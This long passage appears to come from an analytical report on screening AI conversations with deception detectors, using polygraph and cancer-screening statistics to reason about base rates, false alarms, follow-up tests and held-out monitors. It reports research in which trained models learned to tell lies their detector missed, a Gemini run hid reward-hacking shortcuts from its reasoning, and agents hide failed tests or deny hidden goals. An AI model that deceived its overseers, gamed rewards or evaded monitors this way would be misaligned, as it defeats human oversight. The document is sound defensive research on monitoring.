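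Flores and colleagues explain that a score used only for a yes-or-no decision needs to be accurate only around the threshold. An operator who flags everything above 1% does not need to know whether a score of 0.6 really means a 60% chance of a lie. But checking a probability of 1% takes a lot of labelled data, since even 1,000 conversations with that score would contain only about ten lies.

### How many honest samples a low rate requires

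A developer who promises a very low false positive rate needs a large number of honest conversations to prove it. Suppose the developer scores n of them and uses the highest score as the threshold. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, Gao calculates how large n must be for 95% confidence that the true false positive rate is no higher than a target α:

n ≥ log 0.05 / log(1−α)

| Target false positive rate | Honest samples needed |
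|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

These numbers also apply to a threshold chosen in advance if it flags none of the samples. If it flags one, a developer needs about 4,700 samples to prove that the false alarm rate is at most 0.1%. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, half the flags would be correct if the false alarm rate were 0.001%. Proving a rate that low would take about 300,000 samples with none flagged.

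The samples must be independent and resemble the traffic the detector will screen. One of Gao's experiments had only 23 independent honest cases, too few to guarantee even a 10% false positive rate, so Gao's procedure set no threshold. Another experiment had 100, enough to set thresholds for a 10% rate, but on new tasks the main monitors' actual rates were 18.7% to 20.0%. For the monitor with a rate of 18.7%, Gao calculated that a rate that high would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time if the old and new tasks came from the same distribution.

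The samples must also be honest. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a random sample of 3,000 conversations contains about three lies. If one of them has the highest score, the developer will set the threshold too high. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) avoided this problem by testing detectors of AI-written text on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Developers of deception detectors have no similar period when they can be sure every response was honest.

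### False alarms over a long conversation

When a detector scores every response separately, false alarms accumulate over a conversation as they do over years of mammograms. If the false positive rate is 0.1% per response and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 honest responses is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5%

In the study of admissions essays, detectors' false positive rates rose when the researchers combined the several essays that each applicant had submitted.

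Errors within one conversation are unlikely to be independent. If a user asks the model to play a villain, for example, the detector may flag response after response. At the extreme, if it flagged either all 100 responses in a conversation or none, only 0.1% of honest conversations would have a false alarm. According to Gao, the false-alarm rate per conversation is at least the rate per response and at most that rate multiplied by the number of responses, so here it is between 0.1% and 10%.

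Dependence between errors doesn't change the total number of wrongly flagged responses, which would be about 100,000 in a million honest conversations of 100 responses each. Those responses would be spread over about 95,000 conversations if the errors were independent, but would all be in 1,000 conversations if the errors were completely dependent. That would be much less work for reviewers who read whole conversations, but the false alarms would fall repeatedly on the same users or kinds of task. One text-based monitor in Gao's study raised only two false alarms at its stricter setting, both in tasks involving the messaging service Slack.

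An operator who wants a false positive rate of 1% per conversation, and can't assume any dependence between responses, would need a rate of about 0.01% per response. The operator could instead average the scores over the conversation, but a single lie would then have little effect on the result. Kramár and colleagues encountered this trade-off with very long prompts. A linear probe that used the highest value of a moving average wrongly flagged 1.0% of short ordinary prompts and 13.6% of long ones. One that averaged over the whole prompt wrongly flagged only 0.5% of long ordinary prompts, but missed 99% of the attacks hidden in long prompts.

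### What a false alarm costs

A false alarm on a polygraph can put an employee's career at risk. The National Research Council thought false alarms did much more harm with current employees than with job applicants, because security staff learn skills on the job that are hard to use elsewhere, and the agency has to train a replacement. A false alarm on a mammogram can lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

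When a detector wrongly flags a conversation, usually someone just has to read it. The user may never know, and no one has to stop work or undergo a procedure. If each review took ten minutes, the 9,990 false alarms at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 would take 1,665 hours, or about ten months of one person's working time. An AI company could easily afford that to find 950 lies, if the lies were serious. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, about the same amount of review would find only about ten.

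Reviews also have drawbacks besides the wages they require. A false alarm can expose a user's medical or legal problems to a stranger, even though the operator suspects only the model. Reviewers may also become careless when nearly every flag is false. If they overlooked half of the real lies that were flagged, screening with 95% sensitivity would catch fewer than half of all lies. Gao did not measure the burden on reviewers, so those experiments can't show how many false alarms people can handle.

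False alarms can also affect training. In a cheaper version of the method in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, no reviewer checks the flags, and training penalises every flagged response as a lie, including honest ones flagged by mistake. These mistaken penalties did not make the models more deceptive, even when the detector flagged up to about half of the truthful responses. But the researchers did not test whether the penalties made the models less capable.

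The most expensive false alarms may be those that delay a model's release. Suppose a developer tests a model on 10,000 responses and will postpone the release if the detector flags any of them. Even with a false positive rate of 0.01%, an entirely honest model would have a 63% chance of failing, assuming independent errors. A delay could cost the developer far more than reading one transcript, and users would have to wait for the model. The developer therefore needs a much higher threshold for postponing a release than for having someone read a transcript.

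## Planning what follows a positive result

If 1 in 1,000 conversations is deceptive, a detector that catches 95% of deceptive conversations and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones will raise 950 correct flags and 9,990 false alarms per million conversations. The operator then needs a way to tell them apart.

The National Research Council observed that doctors only occasionally screen for conditions this rare. When they do, either the first test is far more accurate than the polygraph, or they have a more accurate second test, such as a biopsy. The polygraph had no such second test, so the council's committee wanted a failed polygraph to lead only to an investigation.

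The National Research Council could not find written standards at any agency for weighing a polygraph result against other evidence. Officials at the Department of Energy first told its committee that their manual was privileged, and later that they were still preparing it. As the committee understood it, investigations there almost always cleared the employee unless he or she had confessed during the test. We would expect this if nearly everyone who failed was innocent, but also if the investigations were bad at finding spies.

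### Serial and parallel testing

In serial testing, only the cases flagged by the first test go on to a second, and a case counts as positive only if both tests flag it. If the tests make their errors independently, the National Research Council explains, the rates multiply:

sensitivity = Se₁ × Se₂

false positive rate = FPR₁ × FPR₂

In parallel testing, every case gets both tests and counts as positive if either one flags it:

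sensitivity = 1 − (1−Se₁)(1−Se₂)

false positive rate = 1 − (1−FPR₁)(1−FPR₂)

Suppose the second test catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 2% of honest conversations. These are the results for a million conversations, of which 1,000 are deceptive:

| | True flags | False alarms | Lies missed | PPV | Second tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test alone | 950 | 9,990 | 50 | 8.7% | 0 |
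| Serial | 760 | 200 | 240 | 79% | 10,940 |
| Parallel | 990 | 29,770 | 10 | 3.2% | 1,000,000 |

Serial testing raises the PPV from 8.7% to 79%, even though the second test is worse than the first on both measures. If the second test were used alone, its flags would be right less than 4% of the time. A second test therefore doesn't have to be as good as a biopsy, provided its errors are independent of the first test's.

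However, serial testing misses 240 lies instead of 50. Lowering the first threshold would catch few of these, because most of the misses occur at the second test. In the bell-curve model, a threshold that caught 99% of lies would flag 5% of honest conversations. After the second test, the operator would catch 32 more lies but have about 800 more false alarms, and would need to run almost five times as many second tests.

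### When both tests make the same mistakes

The table's figure of 200 false alarms is right only if the second detector clears the first detector's false alarms as often as it clears other honest conversations. It may clear them less often. If the first detector reacts to fiction, many of its false alarms will be fiction, and the second detector may react to fiction too. If the second detector flags 30% of the first detector's false alarms, about 3,000 remain and the PPV is only 20%.

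A developer could easily overlook this problem. The first detector falsely flags only 1% of honest conversations, so the second detector could also flag 30% of those false alarms and still have an overall false positive rate of 2%. The correlation between the two detectors' errors on honest conversations would be only about 0.2. The developer has to run the second detector on honest conversations that the first one flagged to find the problem. A sample of 100 would be enough to distinguish a rate of 2% from one of 30%.

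Language models used as judges often have errors this strongly correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten such judges. With n judges and an average correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

n / (1 + (n−1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

Using a judge from another company may help, but it doesn't solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Hossain and colleagues found stronger dependence among accurate frontier judges, including those from different providers.

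Even a different kind of judge may make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models on grading tasks. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, so passing cases from one kind of model to the other helped little. None of these studies tested lie detectors, but an operator who uses two language models to check each other should expect a similar overlap in errors.

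Probes can share errors as well. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that an earlier probe trained on instruction pairs sometimes fired on honest responses because of spurious correlations. A second probe trained on the same pairs would probably repeat many of those false alarms. Repeated polygraph tests have the same weakness. At least one US agency followed a positive polygraph result with a somewhat different polygraph test, but an employee who reacts strongly to any mention of espionage might well fail both.

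By contrast, serial testing works better when the two tests agree about real lies. If the second test also flagged all 950 lies that the first one caught, the operator would lose none of them. The ideal second test would confirm those lies and clear the first test's false alarms.

### The Swedish mammography trial

A Swedish trial tested using AI to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. The trial, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those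 with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 of 420 (80.5%) | 262 of 355 (73.8%) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

With AI support, radiologists found a larger share of the cancers without raising more false alarms. Interim results had also shown a 44% lower reading workload, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). Giving every mammogram a single reading would have cut that workload by 50%.

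The rise in sensitivity probably overstates the benefit. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers over the next two years, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the additional tumours might have caused symptoms later, and others might never have caused any. The trial also can't show how much of the improvement came from the triage and how much from the highlighting. Its strongest result is that radiologists could do much less reading without missing more cancers.

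A radiologist still read every mammogram in the trial. This was sensible, because in a separate study the same version of the software gave its top score to only 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. If nobody had read the lower-scoring mammograms, about one in eight of those cancers could have gone unnoticed. An AI company can't have someone read a million conversations, so it has to check the low-scoring ones with much less effort or not at all.

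### Cheap probes and costlier classifiers

Several groups have built cascades in which a probe scores every case and passes some to a language model, which takes more compute to run. The three described here flag dangerous or harmful conversations rather than lies, but their designs would also suit a deception screen.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, looked for conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as those involving medical advice. Their best probe caught 43% of these at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 55% for the best language model monitor, which used far more compute. They then sent the cases with the least certain probe scores to a language model monitor and averaged the two scores. The combination beat either method alone for every monitor except the strongest, which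 it roughly matched with a fraction of the compute. Adding a monitor weaker than the probe also improved the results, which suggests that the two made different errors.

McKenzie and colleagues selected uncertain cases by how close their scores were to the median. This works in their test sets, where half the conversations are high-stakes. When only 1 conversation in 1,000 is deceptive, a conversation with a median score is almost certainly honest, so an operator should send the highest-scoring conversations for follow-up instead.

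Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a cascade for detecting cyberattack requests. A probe scores each request, and the cascade clears those below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or Flash alone, and some cascades beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars were wide, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain. The cascade also flags the highest-scoring requests without a second check. When screening for rare lies, that would be reasonable only if those flags were nearly always right.

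In Anthropic's cascade for weapons questions, a probe passed about 5.5% of real traffic to a text classifier. The system used about a fortieth as much compute as running an earlier text classifier on all traffic. For the cases passed on, Cunningham and colleagues combined the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight, so a very high probe score could outweigh a somewhat low classifier score. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts to defeat the system.

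Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe's scores correlated less with the text classifier's scores than the scores of two text classifiers did with each other. This supports pairing different kinds of detector. But they measured the correlation on attempted attacks, so it shows that the probe and the text classifier were likely to miss different attacks. What matters most for the second stage of a deception screen is whether they would raise false alarms on different harmless conversations, and the correlation doesn't show that.

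A developer can also use a compute-intensive monitor from the start. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, reports that OpenAI monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's tool-using work in its external deployment for misalignment, which takes significant computing power. Starting with such a monitor avoids missing cases at a first stage that uses little compute, but the developer still needs to follow up on the monitor's flags.

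### Follow-up tests for a flagged response

Developers have more ways to follow up a positive result than polygraph examiners do. Each method can confirm something different but can also repeat some of the first detector's errors.

| Follow-up | What it could confirm | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the same case | How often the model gives the false answer | A prompt that caused one false alarm will probably cause more |
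| Change the context | Whether the answer depends on an incentive, an instruction or a role | The change may also alter what the model believes |
| Read the written reasoning | A plan to mislead the user | The first detector may have relied on the same text |
| Use another kind of detector | That the flag doesn't depend on one method | Both may have learned from the same examples or labels |
| Human review | What the record shows and whether the user was misled | The reviewer may defer to the detector's score |
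| Audit the whole model | A hidden aim behind the response | The audit may never recreate the situation that brings it out |

Rerunning a case works best for frequent lies. If the model lies in half of all runs, 20 reruns will almost certainly reproduce the lie. If it lies in 1 run in 100, 20 reruns have an 82% chance of all being honest, so failing to reproduce the lie doesn't clear the model. For an agent, the developer also has to simulate the tools so that reruns don't repeat real actions, such as deleting files.

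A developer who changes the context should change as little as possible. Hollinsworth and colleagues require the new version to remove the pressure to give a false answer without adding another incentive. A change can also affect what the model believes. On the model trained to get maths questions wrong on purpose, their probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the model doing so. They suggest that without the example, the model may not have believed that it had the hidden goal. If a developer adds such evidence, a model that sincerely denied the goal before might be lying when it denies it again.

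The researchers can also remove some false alarms by adding the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and running the probe twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The final score is the difference between the two scores. If a fictional setting raises both by the same amount, its effect cancels out.

Reading a transcript can't confirm every lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues had two models deny having the same hidden goal, though only one of them had it. With the written reasoning removed, nothing in the transcripts showed which denial was false, but a probe separated the true denials from the false ones almost perfectly. If an operator sent such a probe's flags to a reviewer who read only the transcripts, and dropped every case the reviewer couldn't confirm, the operator would discard correct flags. The written reasoning might have shown which model was lying, but developers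 have several times accidentally put pressure on written reasoning during training, which could teach a model to leave its plans out.

Reviewers also need a standard for confirming a lie. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) gives its automated monitor a list of ten innocent explanations to consider first, including ordinary error, transparent fiction, harmless omission, and a deception the model considered but abandoned. If the evidence doesn't clearly favour deception, the monitor returns "none", which means only that the evidence is insufficient. Human reviewers could use the same list.

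Reviewers should not see the detector's score before deciding. The National Research Council warned that polygraph examiners who see earlier verdicts will agree more often but probably judge less accurately. An operator could also mix some unflagged conversations into the reviewers' queue to see how often they "confirm" lies in those. At ten minutes each, reviewing all 10,940 flags from the first test would take about 1,800 hours. An independent second test would leave 960 flags, which would take 160 hours to review. If the two tests shared errors as in the example above, reviewing the remaining flags would take about 630 hours.

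A full audit is too expensive to repeat for every flag, but its result applies to every copy of the model. Hollinsworth and colleagues caution that harmful behaviour may belong to a persona that appears only in some situations, so probing the model in others may reveal nothing. An audit prompted by a flag should therefore start with the flagged conversation and close variations on it, then move to general questions about the model's goals.

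### After a confirmed case

If a reviewer confirms that a coding agent hid two failed tests, the developer should tell the user, rerun the tests, and check any later work that relied on the agent's report. If a confirmed lie was harmless, for instance because the user had asked the model to bluff in a game, the developer only needs to record it. Treating every confirmed lie as dangerous would repeat the mistake of operating on every small thyroid tumour, including those that would never have caused harm.

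The developer must also consider the model as a whole, since every copy shares the weights that produced the lie. The developer should rerun the case to estimate how often the model lies in it, and search past traffic for similar situations, including conversations that the detector did not flag. If the model invented a tool result, the remedy may be to check its reports against logs automatically. If it concealed sabotage, the developer could reasonably stop using it for that kind of work until an audit is finished.

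Conversations flagged by both tests are not enough to justify restricting a model. Even if the tests' errors were independent, an entirely honest model would produce about 200 such conversations in every million. Before restricting a model, the developer should confirm at least one case with evidence that doesn't come from a detector, such as a log that contradicts the model's report and reruns showing that the model misreports only when the user can't check.

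Some cases will remain unresolved, as many polygraph cases did at the CIA. A developer can avoid leaving such cases open indefinitely by deciding in advance how long an investigation may last, who makes the decision at the end, and what the model may do in the meantime. If the developer then retrains the model to remove the lie, it should keep at least one follow-up test out of the training, so that the test can still detect a model that has only learned to pass the other tests.

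## Interpreting a negative result

Most people who take a screening test pass it. In the National Research Council's example of 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies, an employee's chance of being a spy is 0.1% before the test. With the suspicious threshold, which catches most spies, 8,394 people pass, including 2 spies, so the chance after a pass is 0.024%. With the friendly threshold, which limits false alarms, 9,959 people pass, including 8 spies, so the chance is 0.08%. An agency that used the friendly threshold and trusted everyone who passed would be right about 99.92% of them, hardly better than the 99.9% it would get by trusting every employee without a test.

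The likelihood ratio of a negative measures how much a pass should change anyone's mind. It is the share of guilty people who pass divided by the share of innocent people who pass:

LR− = (1−Se) / (1−FPR)

The negative likelihood ratio is the share of guilty people who pass a test divided by the share of innocent people who pass. Multiplying the odds of guilt before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a pass. A ratio of 0 would mean that a pass proves innocence, and a ratio of 1 would mean that it provides no information about guilt. With the suspicious threshold, 20% of spies and 84% of innocent employees pass, so the ratio is 0.24. With the friendly threshold, 80% of spies and 99.6% of innocent employees pass, so the ratio is 0.80.

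The likelihood ratio of a negative result doesn't depend on the base rate, but its usefulness does. If half the suspects in a criminal case are guilty, a pass with a ratio of 0.24 lowers a suspect's chance of guilt from 50% to 19%, which might change whom the detective questions next. If the chance of guilt is only 0.1% to begin with, a pass with the same ratio will rarely change what a security officer does. A clear mammogram is stronger evidence, with a ratio of about 0.13. It lowers a woman's chance of a cancer diagnosis within a year from 0.66% to 0.09%, although some women still have interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings.

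### Ames and Hanssen

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. He passed CIA polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991, and kept spying until the FBI arrested him in 1994. His case shows that a spy can pass twice, but not how often spies pass, because a spy the polygraph caught early would not have become so notorious. In the example above, two independent passes with the friendly threshold would lower an employee's chance of being a spy only from 0.1% to about 0.06%.

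The National Research Council doubted that three polygraph tests would have exposed the FBI's Robert Hanssen in time. In the Council's bell-curve model, a test that flags 1% of people, roughly the rate the FBI reported after his arrest, catches between 7% and 30% of spies, depending on its accuracy index A. If the three tests made their errors independently, the chance that at least one would have flagged Hanssen was between about 20% and 66%.

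| A | Chance that one test catches him | Chance that he passes all three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 30% | 34% |
| 0.80 | 13% | 66% |
| 0.70 | 7% | 80% |

The committee concluded that such tests would most likely never have caught him unless A was as high as 0.90, a value it thought too optimistic. Even the 34% may be too low, because someone who stays calm in one test may well stay calm in the next.

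### When a pass becomes a clearance

After talking to officials at several agencies, including the FBI, a National Research Council committee believed that many of them regarded anyone who passed a polygraph as "cleared" of suspicion. Agencies also tend not to investigate people who pass, so they are unlikely to catch a deceptive person the test missed. The committee warned that this confidence could lead agencies to relax their other precautions.

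A test that catches some spies can still leave an agency worse off. Suppose an agency's other precautions, such as checks on finances and on access to files, would catch 5 of the 10 spies. If the agency adds the friendly polygraph, the test catches 2 spies and the other precautions catch half of the remaining 8, for a total of 6. But if officials relax those precautions for people who passed, and the precautions then catch only a quarter of the remaining 8, the total falls to 4, one fewer than without the polygraph.

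The committee therefore welcomed the approach of a 2002 commission, headed by John Hamre, on security at the Energy Department's laboratories. The commission had recommended changes in management and technology that would make espionage harder to commit and easier to detect without testing anybody. Such measures also limit the damage from spies who pass a polygraph test.

### A model that raises no flags

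Suppose a developer argues that a model has no hidden goal because it denied having one and a detector did not flag the denial. The strength of this argument depends on the likelihood ratio, which can be calculated from the detector's balanced accuracy B, the average of its sensitivity and specificity:

LR− = 1 − (2B−1) / (1−FPR)

When B is 0.5, the ratio is 1, whatever the false positive rate. The table applies the formula to Cooney and colleagues' median results for models trained to lie. It assumes that each detector wrongly flags 1% of honest denials and that the developer initially thought there was a 10% chance of a hidden goal.

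| Detector | Balanced accuracy | LR− | Chance of a hidden goal after no flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 0.50 | 1.00 | 10% |
| Probe trained on instruction pairs | 0.52 | 0.96 | 9.6% |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.65 | 0.70 | 7.2% |
| Language model reading the written reasoning | 0.82 | 0.35 | 3.8% |

The results of the first two detectors should barely change the developer's opinion. The last detector is more informative, though the way Cooney and colleagues selected the lies probably inflated its accuracy.

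The developer could also ask the model about its goals 100 times, but 100 unflagged denials would lower the 10% to about 0.2% only if the instruction-pair probe's errors were independent. The same weights produce every denial, so a probe that misses a lie once will probably miss it again. Repeating the question is useful only if the new versions differ enough that the probe might catch a lie in one that it missed in another.

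Even a perfect lie detector could not rule out a harmful goal. Cooney and colleagues think it is probably possible to train a model that has such a goal but is not aware enough of it to report it, so its denial would be sincere.

### Two hopes for lie detectors

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for these detectors. Under the "weak hope", a lie detector is one of several tools for auditing a model. It needs only moderate accuracy, and may even detect general misbehaviour rather than lies, as long as it helps auditors find harmful goals. Under the "strong hope", a detector supports confident claims about what a model believes, such as a probability of at least 95% that the model does not believe it has a particular goal.

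The weak hope depends mostly on flags, since auditors can follow up a flag with other methods. The strong hope depends on the absence of flags, and it requires a more sensitive detector when the developer is more suspicious to begin with. For an unflagged denial to lower the chance of a hidden goal from 10% to 5%, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% has to catch at least 53% of the relevant lies. To lower the chance from 50% to 5%, it has to catch about 95%. Cooney and colleagues report that their best probe on one large model, GLM 5.1, had a balanced accuracy of 0.91 for lies the model was instructed to tell. With that accuracy and a false positive rate of 1%, an unflagged denial would lower a 50% chance only to about 15%.

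There is a good argument for pursuing the strong hope anyway. A model carrying out a sophisticated plan may have to be aware of its goal in many contexts, so evidence about its beliefs could reveal more than a few samples of its behaviour would. A single dangerous action might be a mistake the model would rarely repeat, whereas the same action from a model known to hold a harmful goal suggests it will try again. The opposing argument is that developers ultimately want to prevent harmful behaviour, whatever the model believes.

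Current evidence supports only the weak hope. According to Cooney and colleagues, a strong claim would require a measured limit on how many lies the detector misses, and reasons to think that this limit also holds in real use. They propose measuring the limit through contests in which one team builds lying models and another tries to catch them. The first team would have to put at least as much pressure on the detector as the training of a leading model does, though it would usually have far less computing power and data. Cooney and colleagues expect to need several rounds of contests, and are unsure whether the argument for a strong claim will ever be fully satisfactory.

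### How training can defeat a detector

People and models, unlike tumours, may adapt to a test. The National Research Council warned that people who pose serious security threats might learn countermeasures to the polygraph, and a capable model might likewise learn to evade a detector.

A model can learn to evade a deception detector without intending to. Training makes whatever earns a high reward more common. If a flag lowers the reward, the model can raise it by lying less or by telling lies that the detector misses, and training reinforces either one.

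In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied whether training a model with a lie detector makes it honest or teaches it to evade the detector. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with background facts, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The researchers trained a lie-detecting probe on 5% of the data and used it to help simulated human labellers compare the remaining answers. According to *Avoiding AI Deception*, a summary by FAR.AI, the labellers preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time, but the truth to a detected lie 88% of the time.

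They then trained small Llama models on these preferences with two methods. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and training favours those with the highest scores. In DPO, the model learns from a fixed set of answer pairs and does not try out its own. These are the results for three of the trained models:

| Training method | Detector's sensitivity in training | Share of final answers that were lies |
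|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Models trained with GRPO lied in more than 85% of their answers when the detector's sensitivity was below about 70%, and were mostly honest when it was high. With DPO, the lying rate rose more gradually as sensitivity fell, and stayed below 25% at realistic sensitivities. The lying rate also depended on the strength of a penalty for drifting away from the original model, which was fairly honest. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, strengthening this penalty reduced the lying rate with GRPO from 95% to as little as 25%.

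The study's rewards suggest how the dishonest models evaded the detector. An undetected lie earned 2 points, a truthful answer earned 1, and a detected lie lost 1. If the detector caught lies at random with probability s, a lie would earn 2 − 3s points on average, which is more than a truthful answer earns only if s is below a third. But GRPO produced dishonest models even when the detector caught well over half of the lies in the dataset, so the models must have learned to tell the kinds of lie it missed. When they lied, the detector used in training almost never flagged them at the same threshold, so the absence of flags from it would have been useless as evidence of honesty.

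The detector still scored many of the lies higher than truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught some of them but caused more false alarms. The researchers applied the detector to the original model's activations as it read the trained model's answers, so the experiment does not show whether training changed how the trained model represents lies internally.

It is unclear whether the same conditions would make a leading model honest. Cundy and Gleave used one dataset, simulated labellers and models with at most 8 billion parameters. They expect detectors to be more accurate on larger models, which would favour honesty. But larger models learn from fewer examples, so a few undetected lies might be enough to teach them evasion. Modern training also often penalises drift only weakly.

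### Google's accidental penalty

Google has described a case where training put similar pressure on a model's written reasoning. A penalty for taking shortcuts, such as exploiting a grading flaw instead of solving the problem, accidentally applied to the reasoning as well as the answer. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

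Over the run, mentions of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, but features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If these features are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving when it was getting worse.

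In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall in mentions, though it may not have caused the rise in shortcuts. The affected run was small and not part of any production model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

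### Keeping some detectors out of training

Cundy and Gleave also recommend keeping separate monitors out of training. This means the developer should not use those monitors' flags to set rewards or choose training examples.

The rule has limits, partly because penalising one kind of output can also change outputs that developers never penalise. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note on experiments in toy environments, reports that penalising a model for admitting a certain kind of cheating in its answers also made it omit the cheating from its reasoning. A developer could therefore weaken a monitor that reads the reasoning without using that monitor in training.

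A held-out detector may also have the same blind spots as the detector used in training, just as two follow-up tests can make the same errors. A model that evades one detector may then evade the other by accident. The held-out detector should therefore rely on different data and, ideally, a different kind of evidence.

Finally, a developer can train against a held-out detector without meaning to. Suppose the detector flags a model, and the developer retrains and retests the model until a version passes. If every version still lies, and the detector has an independent 90% chance of catching each one, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the first ten passes. A pass on the tenth attempt is much weaker evidence than a pass on the first, so the developer should record every attempt and save at least one detector for the version it intends to release. The developer should also measure that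 detector's sensitivity again on model organisms that have gone through the same training, because the earlier figure may no longer apply.

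## Judging whether the screening programme does good

A developer could measure a detector's accuracy correctly, check every flag and keep the detector out of training, and still not know whether screening prevents any harm. Users might have noticed the same lies without screening, or the lies might never have affected anyone. In medicine, researchers evaluate a screening programme separately from the test it uses, because an accurate test can fail to help patients.

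### Why survival figures mislead

Suppose a man's cancer is diagnosed when it causes symptoms at 67, and he dies of it at 70. If screening had found the cancer at 62 but treatment made no difference, he would still have died at 70, but eight years after his diagnosis instead of three. In a group of such patients, screening would raise the five-year survival rate from 0% to 100% without anyone living longer. This distortion is called lead-time bias, because "lead time" is how much earlier screening finds the cancer.

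Screening also tends to find slow-growing tumours. Suppose 100 fast tumours and 100 slow ones become detectable each year. The fast ones cause symptoms after one year and the slow ones after four, so at any time a test could find 100 fast tumours and 400 slow ones. A perfect test given once would find all 500, of which 80% are slow, although only half of new tumours are. If 20% of patients with fast tumours survive for ten years and 90% of those with slow ones do, the ten-year survival rate is 76% for cancers found by screening and 55% for all new cancers. This difference, called length bias, would appear even if early treatment were useless. Overdiagnosed cancers, which would never have caused symptoms, are the extreme case.

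Randomised trials avoid both errors. Researchers assign people by chance to be screened or not, then count deaths from the disease among everyone in each group, starting on the day of assignment. The comparison therefore doesn't depend on when or how doctors found each cancer.

Deaths take years to accumulate, so researchers in some trials count late-stage cancers instead, assuming that people live longer if doctors find their cancer before it spreads. They have to compare the number of late-stage cancers rather than their share of all cancers found, since that share can fall just because screening finds more early ones.

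Similar errors could affect a deception screen. If a detector flags a coding agent's false report on Monday and a routine log check would have exposed it on Tuesday, the flag is useful only if someone acts on it before then. An auditor who tests a model once a month is more likely to find a deceptive habit that lasts for months than one that appears for a week between updates. The auditor might then wrongly conclude that most deceptive habits last a long time.

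### An accurate cancer test that missed its goal

Galleri, a blood test made by the US company GRAIL, checks fragments of DNA for signs of more than 50 types of cancer. *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis* (Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of NHS-Galleri, a trial of the test in England. The researchers randomly assigned 142,250 people aged 50 to 77 to two groups and took blood from both at up to three annual visits. They tested one group's samples and stored the other's. Participants learned which group they were in only if their test was positive.

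A positive result from the test was far more likely to be correct than one from mammography. Neal, Dolly and colleagues (2026) report in *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* that 937 of 1,801 positive results led to a cancer diagnosis, a positive predictive value of 52%. That is about 0.9 false alarms per cancer found, compared with 13.5 for mammography. The false positive rate was only 0.45%. But the test missed 2,114 cancers that doctors diagnosed within a year, so its sensitivity was 31%.

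The trial's main goal was to reduce late-stage diagnoses of 12 types of cancer that cause most cancer deaths. The researchers had expected a fall of about 20%. These are the numbers of people diagnosed at each stage:

| Stage at diagnosis | Tested group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| I or II (early) | 647 | 559 |
| III | 360 | 287 |
| IV (has spread to distant parts of the body) | 341 | 394 |
| III and IV together | 701 | 681 |

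The number of late-stage cancers did not fall, although the late-stage share of these cancers was lower in the tested group (52%) than in the control group (55%). Sasieni and colleagues put the late-stage rate in the tested group at 1.03 times the control group's rate, with a margin of error from 0.92 to 1.14.

The results for stage IV are more encouraging. The rate was 14% lower in the tested group, although the margin of error just includes no difference. Late-stage diagnoses were 19% more common in the tested group in the first round, but 5% and 12% less common in the second and third. Each of these differences could be due to chance. The first round may have found late-stage cancers before they caused symptoms, while similar cancers in the control group were still undiagnosed. Lead time can therefore also make screening look worse than it is in a trial this short.

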